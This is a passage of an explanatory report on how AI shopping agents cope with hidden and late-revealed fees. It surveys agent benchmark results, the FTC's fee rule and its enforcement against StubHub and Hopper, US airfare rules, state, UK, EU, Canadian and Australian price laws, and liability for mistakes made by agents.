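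The perfect score for the extra item is weak evidence about the supervisors, because Operator had avoided that trick by itself in the first part of the study. It had also stopped to ask the user about the harmful default setting. The recordings therefore show people supervising a fairly careful agent, and they don't show how often a person would remove an extra item that an agent had left in the cart.

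Participants almost always examined the agent's work when it asked for approval, such as before placing an order. This supports using a final approval step to catch extras. But they paid less attention to the rest of the website than when they shopped alone, and several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another said, "I assume (it's) the cheapest one...correct?" when guessing why the agent had chosen a product.

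A supervisor who makes that assumption can't correct a poor comparison. The approval screen for seller A's concert ticket had the same weakness. The screens in the study also changed quickly, and eight participants described switching back and forth between the agent's written plan and its actions. Thirteen said they had to infer the agent's reasons. Watching more closely would not have helped, because the display showed the agent's actions but not its reasons.

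### Mandatory fees that change the ranking

These experiments are better evidence about added extras than about mandatory fees. Cuvin and colleagues required that an agent always be able to complete the task without falling for a dark pattern. An agent can avoid a mandatory resort fee only by going back and choosing another hotel, which none of the tasks described so far requires.

| Test | Late or hidden charge | What the agent should do |
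|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues, sneaking | Mostly avoidable extras | Decline or remove them |
| Ersoy and colleagues | Warranty in the cart | Remove it |
| Tang and colleagues | Extra item in the cart | Remove it |
| Guo and colleagues | Fee behind a link | Open the link |
| Shi and colleagues | Total 20% too high | Stop |

The *CAVEAT* result comes closer, because the model could have chosen a better offer. It made drip-priced purchases in 35 of 60 attempts (58%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 71% if the attempts were independent. One result for one model is not enough to establish how often agents in general make this mistake.

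Tests with several sellers usually leave out fees, as WebMall does. Peeters and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 at best completed 63% of tasks that involved finding the cheapest product and 69% of tasks that involved finding every offer for a specific product. For Qwen 3.6 Plus, the figures were 54% and 69%. Agents therefore seem to have difficulty comparing prices even without fees, and some errors that seem to be caused by a fee revealed late in the purchase may be ordinary search failures.

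Displayed prices can also mislead an agent when there is no hidden charge. In one of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks, two air fryers each cost $882.90, but the page showed one as reduced from $1,669.99. The agent chose that one because it took the higher original price as a sign of better value. The mistake cost the user nothing, but a similar preference would make the user overpay if the discounted product cost more.

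Sponsored listings are a separate cause of overpaying. Ersoy and colleagues' shop always lists a sponsored product first, regardless of the search or sort order. An agent that sorts by price and takes the first item may therefore miss a cheaper one further down, even though every price on the page is complete and correct. Fee disclosure can't fix this, but the agent can avoid it by comparing the listed prices itself. That comparison doesn't protect it from a late fee like hotel A's.

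A direct test could combine WebMall's four shops with a late charge like Shi and colleagues'. One group of runs would show hotel A at $129 and hotel B at $159, and add A's $45 resort fee only at checkout. Another would show A at $174 from the start. If agents chose A more often in the first group, the timing of the fee would be the cause, as in StubHub's experiment. Recording whether the agent opened B's checkout after seeing A's fee would distinguish an agent that missed the fee from one that saw it and didn't go back.

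## What does the FTC's fee rule require, and what can still be left out of the price?

The FTC's Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees requires sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to include every mandatory fee in the prices they show. They can leave out taxes, shipping and optional extras until just before payment, so a compliant price can still be well below what the user pays. The rule does not apply to flights, groceries or most other things people ask agents to buy.

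### From the whole economy to two industries

The FTC could already act against hidden fees under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. In November 2022, the agency asked the public whether it also needed a specific rule against hidden mandatory fees, charges without consent and fees for things with "little or no added value". It received more than 12,000 comments, according to its *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025), which contains the final text and the agency's reasons.

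The FTC's October 2023 proposal covered every industry but would have prohibited only two practices, leaving mandatory fees out of advertised prices and misdescribing fees. Neither the proposal nor the final rule bans worthless fees. A hotel may charge $45 a night for a pool that nobody uses if it includes the $45 in the advertised price and describes the fee truthfully.

After receiving another 60,800 comments, the FTC kept both prohibitions but limited them to live-event tickets and short-term lodging, where it said sellers had used bait-and-switch pricing for years. The economic case was also stronger for this narrower rule because the agency estimated its benefits and costs directly. For the economy-wide version, it had relied on a break-even analysis, which calculates how large the benefits must be to cover the costs. Some commenters objected that this could not justify such a broad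 rule.

The FTC approved the final rule by four votes to one and announced it on December 17, 2024. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, dissented because he thought the FTC should not make new rules under an outgoing administration. He did not criticize the rule's content. The FTC published the rule on January 10, 2025, and it took effect on May 12. Ferguson had become the agency's chair by then and has since enforced the rule.

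### What the text requires

The rule applies to any business that offers, displays or advertises a price for a live-event ticket or a short stay. A "business" can be an individual, such as someone who rents out a spare room. In guidance for small businesses, FTC staff say that third-party platforms, resellers and travel agents must comply too. The guidance does not bind the commissioners.

Concerts, plays and sports matches count as live events, but film screenings generally don't. Short-term lodging includes hotels and home shares but not housing with an ongoing landlord-tenant relationship, and the rule sets no fixed limit on the length of stay. Genuine nonprofits are mostly outside the FTC's jurisdiction, so a nonprofit theater selling its own tickets may be free to keep advertising a base price.

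Section 464.2(a) of the rule requires these businesses to disclose the total price clearly wherever they show any price. The total price is the most a customer must pay for the room or ticket and anything the seller makes them buy with it. Sellers may exclude government charges, shipping and optional extras. Hotel A, which advertised $129 a night and added a $45 resort fee later, must therefore show $174. An agent that sorts by displayed price then puts hotel B, at $159, first.

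Whether a charge is optional depends on how the seller presents it. These examples follow the staff guidance:

| Charge | Must the total price include it? |
|---|---|
| Resort fee that every guest pays | Yes |
| Resort fee that the hotel waives only if a guest objects | Yes |
| Cleaning fee at a vacation rental | Yes |
| Towels, if guests have to pay for them | Yes |
| Card surcharge, with no other practical way to pay | Yes |
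| Card surcharge, with a free way to pay | No |
| Trip protection that the seller has already ticked | Yes |
| Trip protection that the guest has to tick | No |
| Handling charge | Yes |
| Shipping charge that reasonably reflects the cost | No |

Seller A's concert ticket had a total price of $74 without the optional $8 insurance. If the seller selects the insurance by default, FTC staff would expect the total price to be $82. Sellers who follow the guidance therefore have less reason to preselect extras, which agents often failed to remove from the cart in tests.

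Section 464.2(b) requires businesses to display the total price more prominently than any other price, except the final amount of payment once that appears. The total price doesn't reflect discounts that only some customers can get. A loyalty member who never pays hotel A's resort fee may see $174 first but owe only $129, so an agent with the membership details still has to check what the member would owe.

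The prominence requirement may help people more than agents. Under the rule, a disclosure is clear if ordinary consumers would notice it, given features such as its size, contrast and position on the page. An agent that works from screenshots can use those cues, but one that reads the underlying text may find several prices with nothing to indicate which is most prominent.

Section 464.2(c) requires the seller to disclose the amount and purpose of each charge it left out of the price, and the final amount of payment, before the customer consents to pay. Section 464.3 bans misrepresenting fees, including whether they are refundable. The rule does not create a right to a refund, so a hotel can still sell a room on strict terms, but it can't call a cleaning fee refundable if it keeps the fee after a cancellation.

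State laws that protect buyers more than this rule remain in force.

### How much time should it save?

The FTC estimated that the rule would save consumers up to 53 million hours a year spent searching for total prices, worth more than $11 billion over ten years. That is about 12 minutes a year per American adult, at roughly $21 an hour.

The costs look small by comparison. The FTC expected compliance to cost a ticket business $534 to $2,144 a year over ten years, and a US hotel $434 to $2,011. Home-share hosts would pay $30 to $91 once, to rethink their prices. Commenters told the agency that it had underestimated the costs and overestimated the benefits. But at least one assumption raised the cost estimate, because the FTC counted every ticket business as having to change its prices even though some probably complied already.

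The objection to the benefits is stronger. People save search time only if they would otherwise have searched, and most StubHub visitors who saw the fee late did not go back to compare seats. But late fees also made those visitors spend more, which a count of hours does not measure. The FTC listed fewer distorted and abandoned purchases among the benefits it had not quantified. The 53 million hours may therefore overstate the time the rule saves and still understate its value to buyers.

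### One hotel bill under the rule

The staff guidance gives the example of a resort that charges $199 a night plus a mandatory $39 daily fee. Suppose a user wants two nights there on a $500 budget. The taxes and parking charge below are invented.

| Two nights | Amount | Must the total price include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Room at $199 a night | $398.00 | Yes |
| Resort fee at $39 a night | $78.00 | Yes |
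| **Total price** | **$476.00** | |
| Taxes at 14% | $66.64 | No |
| **Final amount at checkout** | **$542.64** | |
| Optional parking, paid at the hotel | $60.00 | No |
| **Full cost for a guest with a car** | **$602.64** | |

Without the rule, the agent might have seen a price of $398, which would have appeared to leave $102 of its $500 budget. It now sees $476, but will still go $42.64 over budget if it treats that as the final price. The resort has not broken the rule as long as it shows the $542.64 total before asking for payment.

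An agent that knows the tax rate can allow for it. If B is the budget, E the cost of the extras the user needs and *t* the tax rate, the stay fits the budget when the total price is no more than

(B − E)/(1 + *t*),

assuming that the tax applies to the whole total price and the extras are tax-free. With a $500 budget, the limit is $438.60 for a guest without a car and $385.96 for one who has to park.

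Reading the final amount is safer than estimating tax, and an agent that refuses to pay more than $500 at checkout won't buy this stay. But a strict limit on the checkout payment doesn't limit the full cost. With a $550 budget, the agent could book the stay for $542.64, and the guest would then pay $60 at the hotel for parking.

Taxes can also change which hotel is cheapest. With a 14% tax, the resort's $238 a night becomes $271.32. A hotel just outside the city that displays $245 and charges 8% tax costs $264.60. Both displayed prices comply with the rule, but an agent that ranks hotels by displayed price chooses the more expensive one.

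### Does the rule bind a company whose agent displays prices?

Suppose an AI assistant tells a user that hotel A costs $129 a night and leaves out the resort fee. Neither the rule nor the staff guidance mentions AI, so the assistant's developer has broken the rule only if the rule's general terms cover this situation.

Read literally, the rule's terms cover the developer. The developer is a "business" because it offers a service, and it has displayed a price for lodging without the total price. The rule does not require the business to own the room or take the payment. FTC staff also write that intermediaries must display the total price if they "display pricing information for the seller".

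The developer could reply that its agent displays prices for the buyer, while the platforms, resellers and travel agents in the guidance help to sell tickets and rooms. An agent that opens a hotel's website at a user's request is closer to an assistant taking notes. If every display counted, the rule might also apply to the maker of the web browser that shows the hotel's page, which the FTC probably didn't intend.

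The case for applying the rule to an AI company is strongest when the company takes bookings, earns commissions or shows sponsored offers, because it then does much the same job as a travel website. The case is weakest when the agent only reads pages in the user's own browser. Many shopping agents fall between these two, and the rule's text does not make clear whether it covers them.

It is also unclear who is responsible for a misreported price. FTC staff expect sellers to give online marketplaces accurate information about fees. If hotel A supplies the correct price of $174 and the model outputs $129, the hotel has met that expectation, but the guidance has no example of an intermediary that misreports a correct price. The FTC could also consider such an error under Section 5, which does not depend on the rule's definitions.

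The seller must disclose the final amount before "the consumer consents to pay", but it's unclear when that consent happens if an agent buys without asking the user to approve each purchase. A user who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month has arguably consented before any seller has named a price. The moment of consent could instead be when the agent submits the order, but then the seller has disclosed the price to software, and the person paying may never see it. The FTC wrote the rule for a customer who looks at the checkout page. Until the FTC or a court addresses delegated purchases, users can't count on the rule to make sure they see the final price.

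### StubHub and Hopper

The FTC has used the rule against StubHub, the ticket website whose experiment showed how much revealing fees late can raise spending. According to the FTC, StubHub still displayed prices without mandatory fees from May 12 to 14, 2025, the rule's first three days. Demand was high because the National Football League was about to announce its schedule. The first two price displays buyers saw often left out fees, and the third listed the fees without adding them up.

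StubHub agreed in April 2026 to pay $10 million, which will go to people who bought tickets on those days. The case rests on both the rule and the FTC Act. Bloomberg Law's *Stubhub to Pay $10 Million in FTC Ticket Prices Case* (2026) reports that Ferguson accused the company of choosing to "slow-walk compliance".

The $35 million settlement with Hopper, a travel booking app, in July 2026 was larger but relied much less on the rule. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) concerns two supposedly optional charges, a "Tip" for Hopper and a customer service product called VIP Support. In a 2022 example, a customer booking a flight saw a "Total" of $997.85 and then a button marked "Swipe to Book". Further down the screen, Hopper had already selected a $3 tip and VIP Support for $25. A customer who swiped without scrolling paid $1,025.85. An agent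 with a $1,000 limit could have exceeded it by relying on the figure labeled "Total".

Hopper had tested how the presentation of the tip affected customers in 2018, according to the complaint.

| Presentation of the tip | Share of customers who paid |
|---|---|
| Hidden, already selected | 75% |
| Visible, already selected | 25% |
| Visible, not selected | 15% |
| Hidden, not selected | 8% |

When Hopper preselected the charge, hiding it tripled the share of customers who paid. A 2023 test of VIP Support on flights had a similar result. About 37% of customers paid for it when it was hidden and preselected, compared with 1.8% when it was visible and they had to opt in. These figures are stronger evidence that most people didn't want the charges than customer complaints are.

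Five of the six counts against Hopper are based on Section 5 and cover the preselected charges, the promise of "no hidden fees" and false claims about Hopper's products. Only the sixth, about tips on lodging, is based on the fee rule. Hopper had moved the tip to a screen that offered $1, $5 or $9, with no button for paying nothing. The FTC alleged violations of the rule only for lodging booked since May 12, 2025, because the rule did not apply before then and has never covered flights or car rentals.

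Hopper (2026) responded that the allegations mainly concerned outdated displays it had dropped by mid-2023, and that the FTC had raised no issues with its current app. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which alleges that Hopper resumed charging preselected fees in late 2023, in a more visible place, and includes a screenshot of the tip screen from September 2025. Hopper settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

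The settlement imposes stricter duties on Hopper than the rule does. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) requires the company to show the total price for every kind of travel booking, including flights, and to include in that price anything it selects by default. Hopper must also get a customer's express consent to each charge.

Hopper's $35 million settlement is less impressive as a deterrent. It equals about 41% of the roughly $86 million that Tips and VIP Support brought in from 2021 through 2023, and Hopper can pay it in twelve installments. The money is for refunds and other relief for consumers, and the settlement includes no civil penalties, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC settles with Hopper over hidden fee practices*.

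### Fee cases that rest on other law

Many of the FTC's recent fee cases don't use the rule. In December 2025, Greystar, a large apartment manager, agreed to pay $24 million to the FTC and Colorado over advertised rents that left out fixed monthly fees (DLA Piper, 2025). The same month, Alston & Bird (2025) described a case in which the FTC alleged that Instacart, a delivery service, advertised free delivery on first orders while charging new customers a mandatory service fee.

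On November 6, 2026, the FTC and authorities in Arizona, Colorado, Indiana and Utah sued Progress Residential, which manages single-family rental homes, and its owner, Pretium Partners (Richards, 2026, *Progress Residential to pay $49.75 million to settle FTC lawsuit*). The companies agreed to pay $49.75 million to settle claims about hidden rental fees and withheld deposits. They deny the allegations (Wenk, 2026, *Progress Residential, Pretium agree to $50M settlement over deceptive pricing claims*). The proposed order would require them to advertise true rental prices and disclose fees clearly (Newsroom America, 2026, *Progress Residential and Pretium Partners to Pay $49.75 Million*).

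A week earlier, Newsroom America reported that the FTC and nine states were suing Toast, a restaurant software company, over hidden fees and unwanted add-ons. Toast is probably the company behind the 99-cent takeout charge in Money Talks News' *The FTC Just Went After 3 Companies for Hidden Fees* (2026).

| Case | Does it rest on the fee rule? |
|---|---|
| StubHub | Yes, together with the FTC Act |
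| Hopper | Only for tips on lodging; the rest is under the FTC Act |
| Greystar | No; FTC Act, a financial privacy law and Colorado law |
| Instacart | No; FTC Act and a law on online subscriptions |
| Progress Residential | No; the rule excludes long-term rentals |
| Toast | No; restaurant services are outside the rule |

The FTC can pursue hidden fees without the rule, and it wrote that the deception the rule bans was already illegal. The rule adds a definite standard for ticket sellers and hotels, and it lets the FTC recover money more efficiently when they break it. For an AI agent comparing offers, the standard matters more than the refunds because it puts mandatory fees into the price before the agent chooses.

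The FTC may extend that approach to other purchases. According to *FTC targets rental housing industry*, Ferguson has announced work on a separate rule for rental housing fees. In April 2026, the agency asked for comments on whether online food and grocery delivery needs one too.

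## Which rules apply to air fares, other purchases and other countries?

A US air fare must include taxes and every mandatory charge, but it doesn't have to include bag fees. The United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia also require most consumer prices to include taxes, while US state laws and Canada's national law generally let sellers leave out sales tax. An agent can compare displayed prices directly only when sellers calculate them in the same way and the prices cover everything the user needs.

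### What a US air fare includes

The US Department of Transportation's full-fare rule, issued in 2011, treats an advertised fare as unfair and deceptive unless it is the entire price the customer must pay. According to the department's *Buying a Ticket*, that price includes government taxes and any surcharge the airline makes every passenger pay. The rule applies to online travel agencies as well as airlines.

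Bags, seat selection and insurance are optional services, so the fare doesn't have to include them. Airlines and ticket agents may not preselect them, but Hopper preselected two charges on flight bookings, so an AI agent still has to check the order. Airlines must link to their baggage fees from their homepage and from the first screen that quotes a fare for a specific trip. An AI agent can follow that link without starting a booking, but it may find only a range of prices.

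The full-fare rule currently requires the total fare to be more prominent than its parts. In July 2026, the US Department of Transportation proposed letting airlines display the parts as prominently as the total (*Enhancing Flexibility of Air Fare Price Advertising*, 2026). The department also asked whether it should repeal the whole rule.

*It could soon be harder to see the full price* (Petrow-Cohen, 2026) gives an example of what repeal could hide. A JetBlue flight from Los Angeles to London had a base fare of $21 and $328 in taxes and fees, including a $290 fee from the airline itself. In the table, the other $38 is assumed to have gone to governments.

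| Approach | Price the airline could show first |
|---|---|
| Current rule | $349 |
| DOT's main proposal | $349, with the $21 equally prominent |
| Government charges left out, as the FTC allows for hotels | $311 |
| Base fare alone | $21 |

Repeal would not automatically permit the $21 display, because a separate 1970 tax law requires advertisements to state the fare and certain taxes as one total, at least as prominently as either part. But the maximum penalty under that law is $100 per violation. DOT could still act against individual airlines for deceptive pricing, although a case may end too late to help an agent comparing fares today much.

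Two airline trade groups, Airlines for America and the International Air Transport Association, want to show taxes later in the booking. They argue that the rule hides how much of the fare goes to the government, and that taxes are generally uniform, so customers could easily add them. Leaving out the tax would not change which offer was cheapest if every offer carried the same tax, but DOT found in 2011 that routes with several connections often combined lower base fares with higher taxes and fees. An agent that sorted those fares before tax could therefore miss the cheapest flight.

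Airlines have also argued that the rule violates their freedom of speech. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2012, but DOT now thinks later Supreme Court decisions have weakened the ruling. DOT accepted comments on its proposal until August 21, 2026. The 2011 requirement stays in effect unless DOT finalizes a change.

### The 2024 rule on bag and change fees

In April 2024, DOT tried to make bag fees visible during the search. Its final rule required airlines and ticket agents to show the fees for bags, changes and cancellations whenever they displayed fares and schedules. The fees shown had to be specific to the passenger or itinerary. Airlines also had to give accurate, current fee data to the companies that would display it.

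Under the rule, search results would have shown flight X's $45 bag fee with its $118 fare, so an AI agent could have found the fee without starting a booking. An AI company that did not count as a ticket agent might have had no right to the data, but its agent could have read the fees on other companies' pages.

Airlines challenged the rule, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended it on July 29, 2024, according to Reed Smith's *Fifth Circuit stays DOT rule on disclosure of ancillary service fees*. In a January 2025 decision by three judges of that court, Judge Haynes wrote that DOT had the authority to make such rules but had not followed the required procedure. DOT had not let the public comment on a study it relied on, which measured how many consumers find fee information relevant to their search. The judges sent the rule back to DOT to fix this.

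On February 3, 2026, the full Fifth Circuit went further and struck down the rule in *Airlines for America v. United States Department of Transportation*. The judges noted that DOT, by then under a new administration, had conceded the violation and accepted this remedy. They did not decide whether DOT has the authority to require such disclosures, so a later administration could try again with a proper comment period.

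DOT restored the 2011 rules on July 1, 2026, a change that Crowell & Moring's *A Busy Week for Aviation Regulatory Developments* (2026) calls a major victory for the airline industry. Travel News' *US drops airline fee transparency rule* explains that airlines must still disclose bag fees but don't have to show them in the initial search results. DOT is planning another rule on these fees, and its working title, "Increasing Flexibility on Disclosure of Airline Ancillary Fees", suggests that it will not restore the 2024 requirements.

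*DOT to Ban Extra Fees For Family Seating on Flights* (Vasile, 2026) reports that DOT plans to finalize a ban on extra fees for seating young children with their parents by the end of 2026. American, Alaska, Frontier, Hawaiian and JetBlue already guarantee adjacent seats at no extra cost for a child aged 13 or under and an accompanying adult, but United, Delta, Southwest and Allegiant do not. Until the ban takes effect, an agent booking for a family should add any seat charges to the fare before comparing these airlines.

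### Canceling within 24 hours

When a passenger books at least seven days before departure, DOT requires the airline to either hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or allow free cancellation within 24 hours. The airline chooses which to offer, so an agent that pays immediately may lose the protection if the airline offers only holds.

An airline that offers cancellation must return the full amount to the original form of payment. It can suggest a travel credit instead, but may not preselect the credit or display it more prominently than the refund, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-Hour Reservation Requirement* (2013). A passenger who wants to cancel half of a round trip may have to cancel the whole trip if the price depended on buying both halves together.

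The rule does not entitle passengers to free changes, even to correct a misspelled name. They can cancel and book again, but the fare may have risen. Some airlines, including American, offer more than the rule requires.

The rule does not cover tickets from online travel agencies and other third-party agents, although these sellers may offer similar terms. A slightly cheaper ticket can therefore be the worse choice. Suppose an airline sells flight Y for $176 with a 24-hour refund, and an online agency sells it for $170 with no refund. By the earlier formula, the airline's ticket is cheaper on average if the chance of canceling within a day is above 1 − 170/176, or about 3.4%. A user who first sees the ticket after the agent has bought it could easily be that likely to cancel.

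If an AI agent fills in the forms on an airline's own website, the booking probably counts as direct. If the agent books through a travel company's software, the user may have no 24-hour right. DOT's guidance predates such agents and does not address them.

An agent searching for the lowest fare is also likely to find pricing errors, such as DOT's example of a $1 first-class ticket from New York to Dubai. The airline may cancel a mistaken fare, but must refund it and reimburse reasonable expenses the passenger incurred because of the booking, such as a non-refundable hotel. The passenger still has no flight after a cancellation, so an agent that finds a suspiciously low fare should wait before booking anything that depends on it.

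### State laws on other purchases

Some US states' fee laws cover far more than the hotels and event tickets in the FTC's rule. California's law, in force since July 2024, applies to most consumer goods and services. The advertised price must include every mandatory charge except government taxes and fees and the actual, reasonable cost of shipping. Restaurants may add service charges separately if they display them clearly.

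Massachusetts introduced similar regulations in September 2025. They follow the FTC's definition of the total price closely, including its exceptions for government charges and shipping, but apply it across most industries. They also cover free trials and subscriptions that renew automatically.

Minnesota's law, which took effect in January 2025, lets sellers exclude taxes from the advertised price but not fees that a buyer can't reasonably avoid. Under a separate rule, delivery apps must disclose their additional fees when the customer chooses a shop or an item, early enough for an agent to compare apps before it fills a cart. Virginia's fee law followed in July 2025 and Colorado's in January 2026. New Jersey officials are also seeking tighter regulation and enforcement, according to Law360's *NJ Launches Push To Crack Down On Consumer 'Junk Fees'*.

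Elsewhere in the US, buyers of most goods depend on general laws against deception. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* of October 13, 2026 reports that the FTC, Utah and Nevada sued a contact lens retailer that month, alleging that its advertised prices left out substantial mandatory fees. A lawsuit like this may bring refunds, but an agent can't assume that every other retailer includes mandatory fees in its advertised prices.

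State laws are unlikely to help with air fares. DOT maintains that the Airline Deregulation Act prevents states from regulating fare advertising, and in 1992 the Supreme Court blocked several states from enforcing their own guidelines on it. If DOT repealed the full-fare rule, California probably could not replace it with a state rule.

### The UK, the EU, Canada and Australia

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act comes closest to making the displayed price equal the full cost. Its consumer protection rules took effect in April 2025, and Pinsent Masons notes that fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. When a seller invites consumers to buy something at a stated price, that price must include all taxes and charges they cannot avoid. If the seller cannot calculate the total in advance, it must explain how it will calculate the total. The price must also include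 delivery charges unless the buyer can avoid them.

The treatment of tax and delivery can change which of the three ticket sellers from the first example an agent chooses. Under the UK rule, they would display $79, $73 and $81, which are their full costs, and an agent that sorted by price would choose seller B. Under California's rule, they would display $74, $68 and $66, and the agent would choose seller C, whose $10 courier charge makes it the most expensive.

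EU law requires the displayed price of a flight from an EU airport to always include unavoidable and foreseeable taxes, charges and fees. Airlines must show the prices of optional extras at the start of the booking process, which is earlier than US rules require, and customers must opt in to any extras. An agent may still have to begin a booking with each airline to compare the prices of extras.

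The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that airlines may charge for checked bags but not for hand luggage of reasonable size and weight. It did not define "reasonable", and budget airlines still charge for larger cabin bags. Spain fined five of them a total of €179 million in November 2024, partly over these charges, and the airlines contested the fines. An agent comparing fares should therefore include the cabin bag charge, even if the passenger might later get the money back.

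For other purchases in the EU, prices must include taxes and unavoidable charges, but sellers can usually list delivery separately. Even after an agent has made a mistake, an EU consumer does not have to pay additional charges that an online seller failed to disclose before the contract, and can reclaim payments for extras that the seller had preselected.

Canada's Competition Act treats a price as misleading if buyers can't get it because of fixed, obligatory charges. Sellers may leave out amounts that the law imposes on the buyer, such as sales tax. A separate regulation requires advertised fares for flights from Canada to include taxes.

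The best-known case under the Canadian provision concerns Cineplex, a cinema chain that added a C$1.50 booking fee to most tickets sold online. The fee appeared on the ticket selection page, but customers had to scroll down to see it. Cineplex argued that it had disclosed the fee early enough and that people could avoid it by buying at the cinema. In September 2024, Canada's Competition Tribunal rejected these arguments and ordered the company to pay almost C$39 million, roughly what the fee had brought in. Cineplex appealed. An agent that works from screenshots could miss such a fee by not scrolling, just as a customer could, while one that reads the page's text might find it.

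Australian sellers must prominently display a single price that includes taxes and every mandatory charge they can calculate. They can leave delivery out of that price, but must also display the minimum delivery charge if they know it. Seller C would list its ticket at $71 plus $10 for the courier, so an agent that added the two numbers could choose correctly.

### Which displayed prices can an agent compare?

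The table shows whether the first displayed price must include each charge. The rows for US states, the EU, Canada and Australia describe the law in 2025.

| Purchase | Mandatory fees | Taxes | Delivery | Bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US flights | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| US event tickets and short stays | Yes | No | No | Not applicable |
| California and Massachusetts, most purchases | Yes | No | No | Not applicable |
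| Minnesota, most purchases | Yes | No | Special rule for delivery apps | Not applicable |
| UK, most purchases | Yes | Yes | If unavoidable | No |
| EU flights | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | Only reasonable hand luggage |
| EU, most other purchases | Yes | Yes | Usually separate | Not applicable |
| Canada, most purchases | If fixed | No, except on flights | If fixed and unavoidable | No |
| Australia, most purchases | Yes | Yes | Separate, with any known minimum | No |

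A traveler with only a small backpack can compare US air fares directly if the bag fits each airline's free allowance and the refund terms don't matter. For a larger bag, the agent has to add each airline's bag fee. UK shop prices are also directly comparable if the user accepts the cheapest way of receiving the goods. Next-day delivery is usually optional, so someone who needs it has to add its cost.

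An agent can rank US hotels by displayed price if they all charge the same tax rate and the user needs no extras. For online shopping in the US, it should add shipping before ranking offers, because shipping charges often differ between shops.

Comparisons between different kinds of purchase can mislead even when every seller follows the rules. DOT's full-fare rule also covers a hotel stay that a company sells only with a flight, so the package price must include the hotel taxes that the customer pays the company. A hotel that sells the room separately can leave those taxes out of its advertised price.

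Suppose an agent is choosing between a $700 package and buying separately a $200 flight and the two-night resort stay that the FTC's rule allows the hotel to display at $476. The displayed prices of the flight and stay total $676, which is $24 less than the package. But the resort's final bill is $542.64, which brings the total to $742.64. If the $700 covers everything, the package is $42.64 cheaper.

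The cases against StubHub and Cineplex show that an agent also can't assume sellers follow the rule, so it still has to check final amounts.

### Who answers for an AI agent's mistakes?

The clearest answer on misleading prices comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. It says they should test the agent before use, monitor it and correct problems quickly. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out, but it indicates how the CMA will apply the laws that are binding.

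One of the CMA's examples is a comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The results should be accurate and match the customer's criteria. The service should also disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranked the results and whether it has links with suppliers. If such an agent told a UK customer that hotel A cost $129 and left out the resort fee, the business running the agent could not avoid responsibility by blaming the model.

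How this applies to a general assistant such as ChatGPT is less certain. Its developer could argue, as it could under the FTC's rule, that the assistant displays prices on the buyer's behalf. The CMA's guidance contains no example of an assistant that works for the buyer across other companies' websites.

The guidance also does not explain who pays when a buyer's agent orders the wrong thing. UK consumers can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days, whoever made the mistake. That right does not cover flights, hotel rooms for specific dates, event tickets or fresh food. For those, the user would depend on the seller's refund terms or a claim against the agent's provider. UK law requires businesses to perform services with reasonable care and skill, but the user would have to show that the provider had not done so.

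In the US, neither the FTC's guidance on its fee rule nor DOT's guidance on cancellations covers mistaken orders by AI agents. Most states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 under which software can form a contract even if no person reviews the terms. The Act lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with a seller's software, but only if that software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error.

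The Act does not make clear whether a mistake by the buyer's agent counts as the buyer's mistake. Even if it counts, the claim would probably fail if the checkout page let the agent review the order before paying, because the agent would have had a chance to correct the error.

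## Can an agent find out the full cost before it commits?

An agent can normally read the amount due on the last page before payment. But it mostly compares offers on earlier pages, which rarely contain enough information to work out the full cost. It can often still choose correctly by calculating the least and the most that each offer could cost.

### When do a merchant's pages settle the price?

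De Valois-Franklin and colleagues kept the request the same and varied the merchant, whereas most tests of shopping agents vary the agent and keep the websites the same. They split each request into criteria, such as the right dates, a total within the budget and acceptable refund terms, and used the merchant's own pages to rate each one. The examples in the table are invented.

| Rating | Meaning | Example for a $500 budget |
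|---|---|---|
| Determinate | The pages settle the question | $476 for the chosen dates, including tax |
| Indeterminate | The agent read the pages, but they leave the question open | $476 plus tax, with no tax rate |
| Unknown | The agent could not see the evidence | The website blocked the agent |

An agent can tell whether an offer fits a budget without knowing the exact total. If the pages guarantee that a stay costs no more than $490, it fits a $500 budget. The agent can confirm an offer only if the pages show that it meets every criterion, but can reject it for one clear failure, such as "no refunds" when the buyer needs a refundable booking.

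An agent has to handle indeterminate terms differently from unknown ones. It can look up a missing tax rate, but an agent blocked by a website needs the user's help or another permitted way to get access.

### An airline, a resort, a subscription and a hotel

On September 29, 2026, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues tried one request at each of four large consumer brands. Each request had seven criteria, including a strict budget and a refund or cancellation condition.

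| Merchant | Full cost | Refund or cancellation terms | Criteria settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Clear and within budget | Two pages seemed to conflict | 6 of 7 |
| Resort | No information about tax | Clear, but too strict for the buyer | 6 of 7 |
| Subscription with hardware | Hardware price, shipping and tax missing | Covered only the hardware | 3 of 7 |
| Hotel | Fee notice missing for the chosen dates | Left to the booking confirmation | 5 of 7 |

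None of the four offers could be confirmed as suitable. The airline came closest because its fares included taxes and carrier charges. But one of its pages listed penalty-free cancellation within 24 hours, while another listed part of the fare as non-refundable.

The missing tax at the resort did not matter because the buyer required free cancellation until the day before arrival, which the resort clearly did not allow. An agent that checks refund terms first can reject such an offer without spending time on the tax.

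The hotel's website showed a mandatory nightly fee, and how it was taxed, for its default dates. When the researchers switched to the requested dates, the notice disappeared. The hotel may not have charged the fee on those nights, or the page may have left it out. The benchmark does not count an unknown fee as zero, and an agent shouldn't either. An agent that had looked only at the requested dates would have had no reason to suspect a fee, so checking a second set of dates can be worthwhile.

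The subscription service showed its remaining charges only in the order process. Its robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors should stay out of, included that process. An agent that respects the file cannot find the total.

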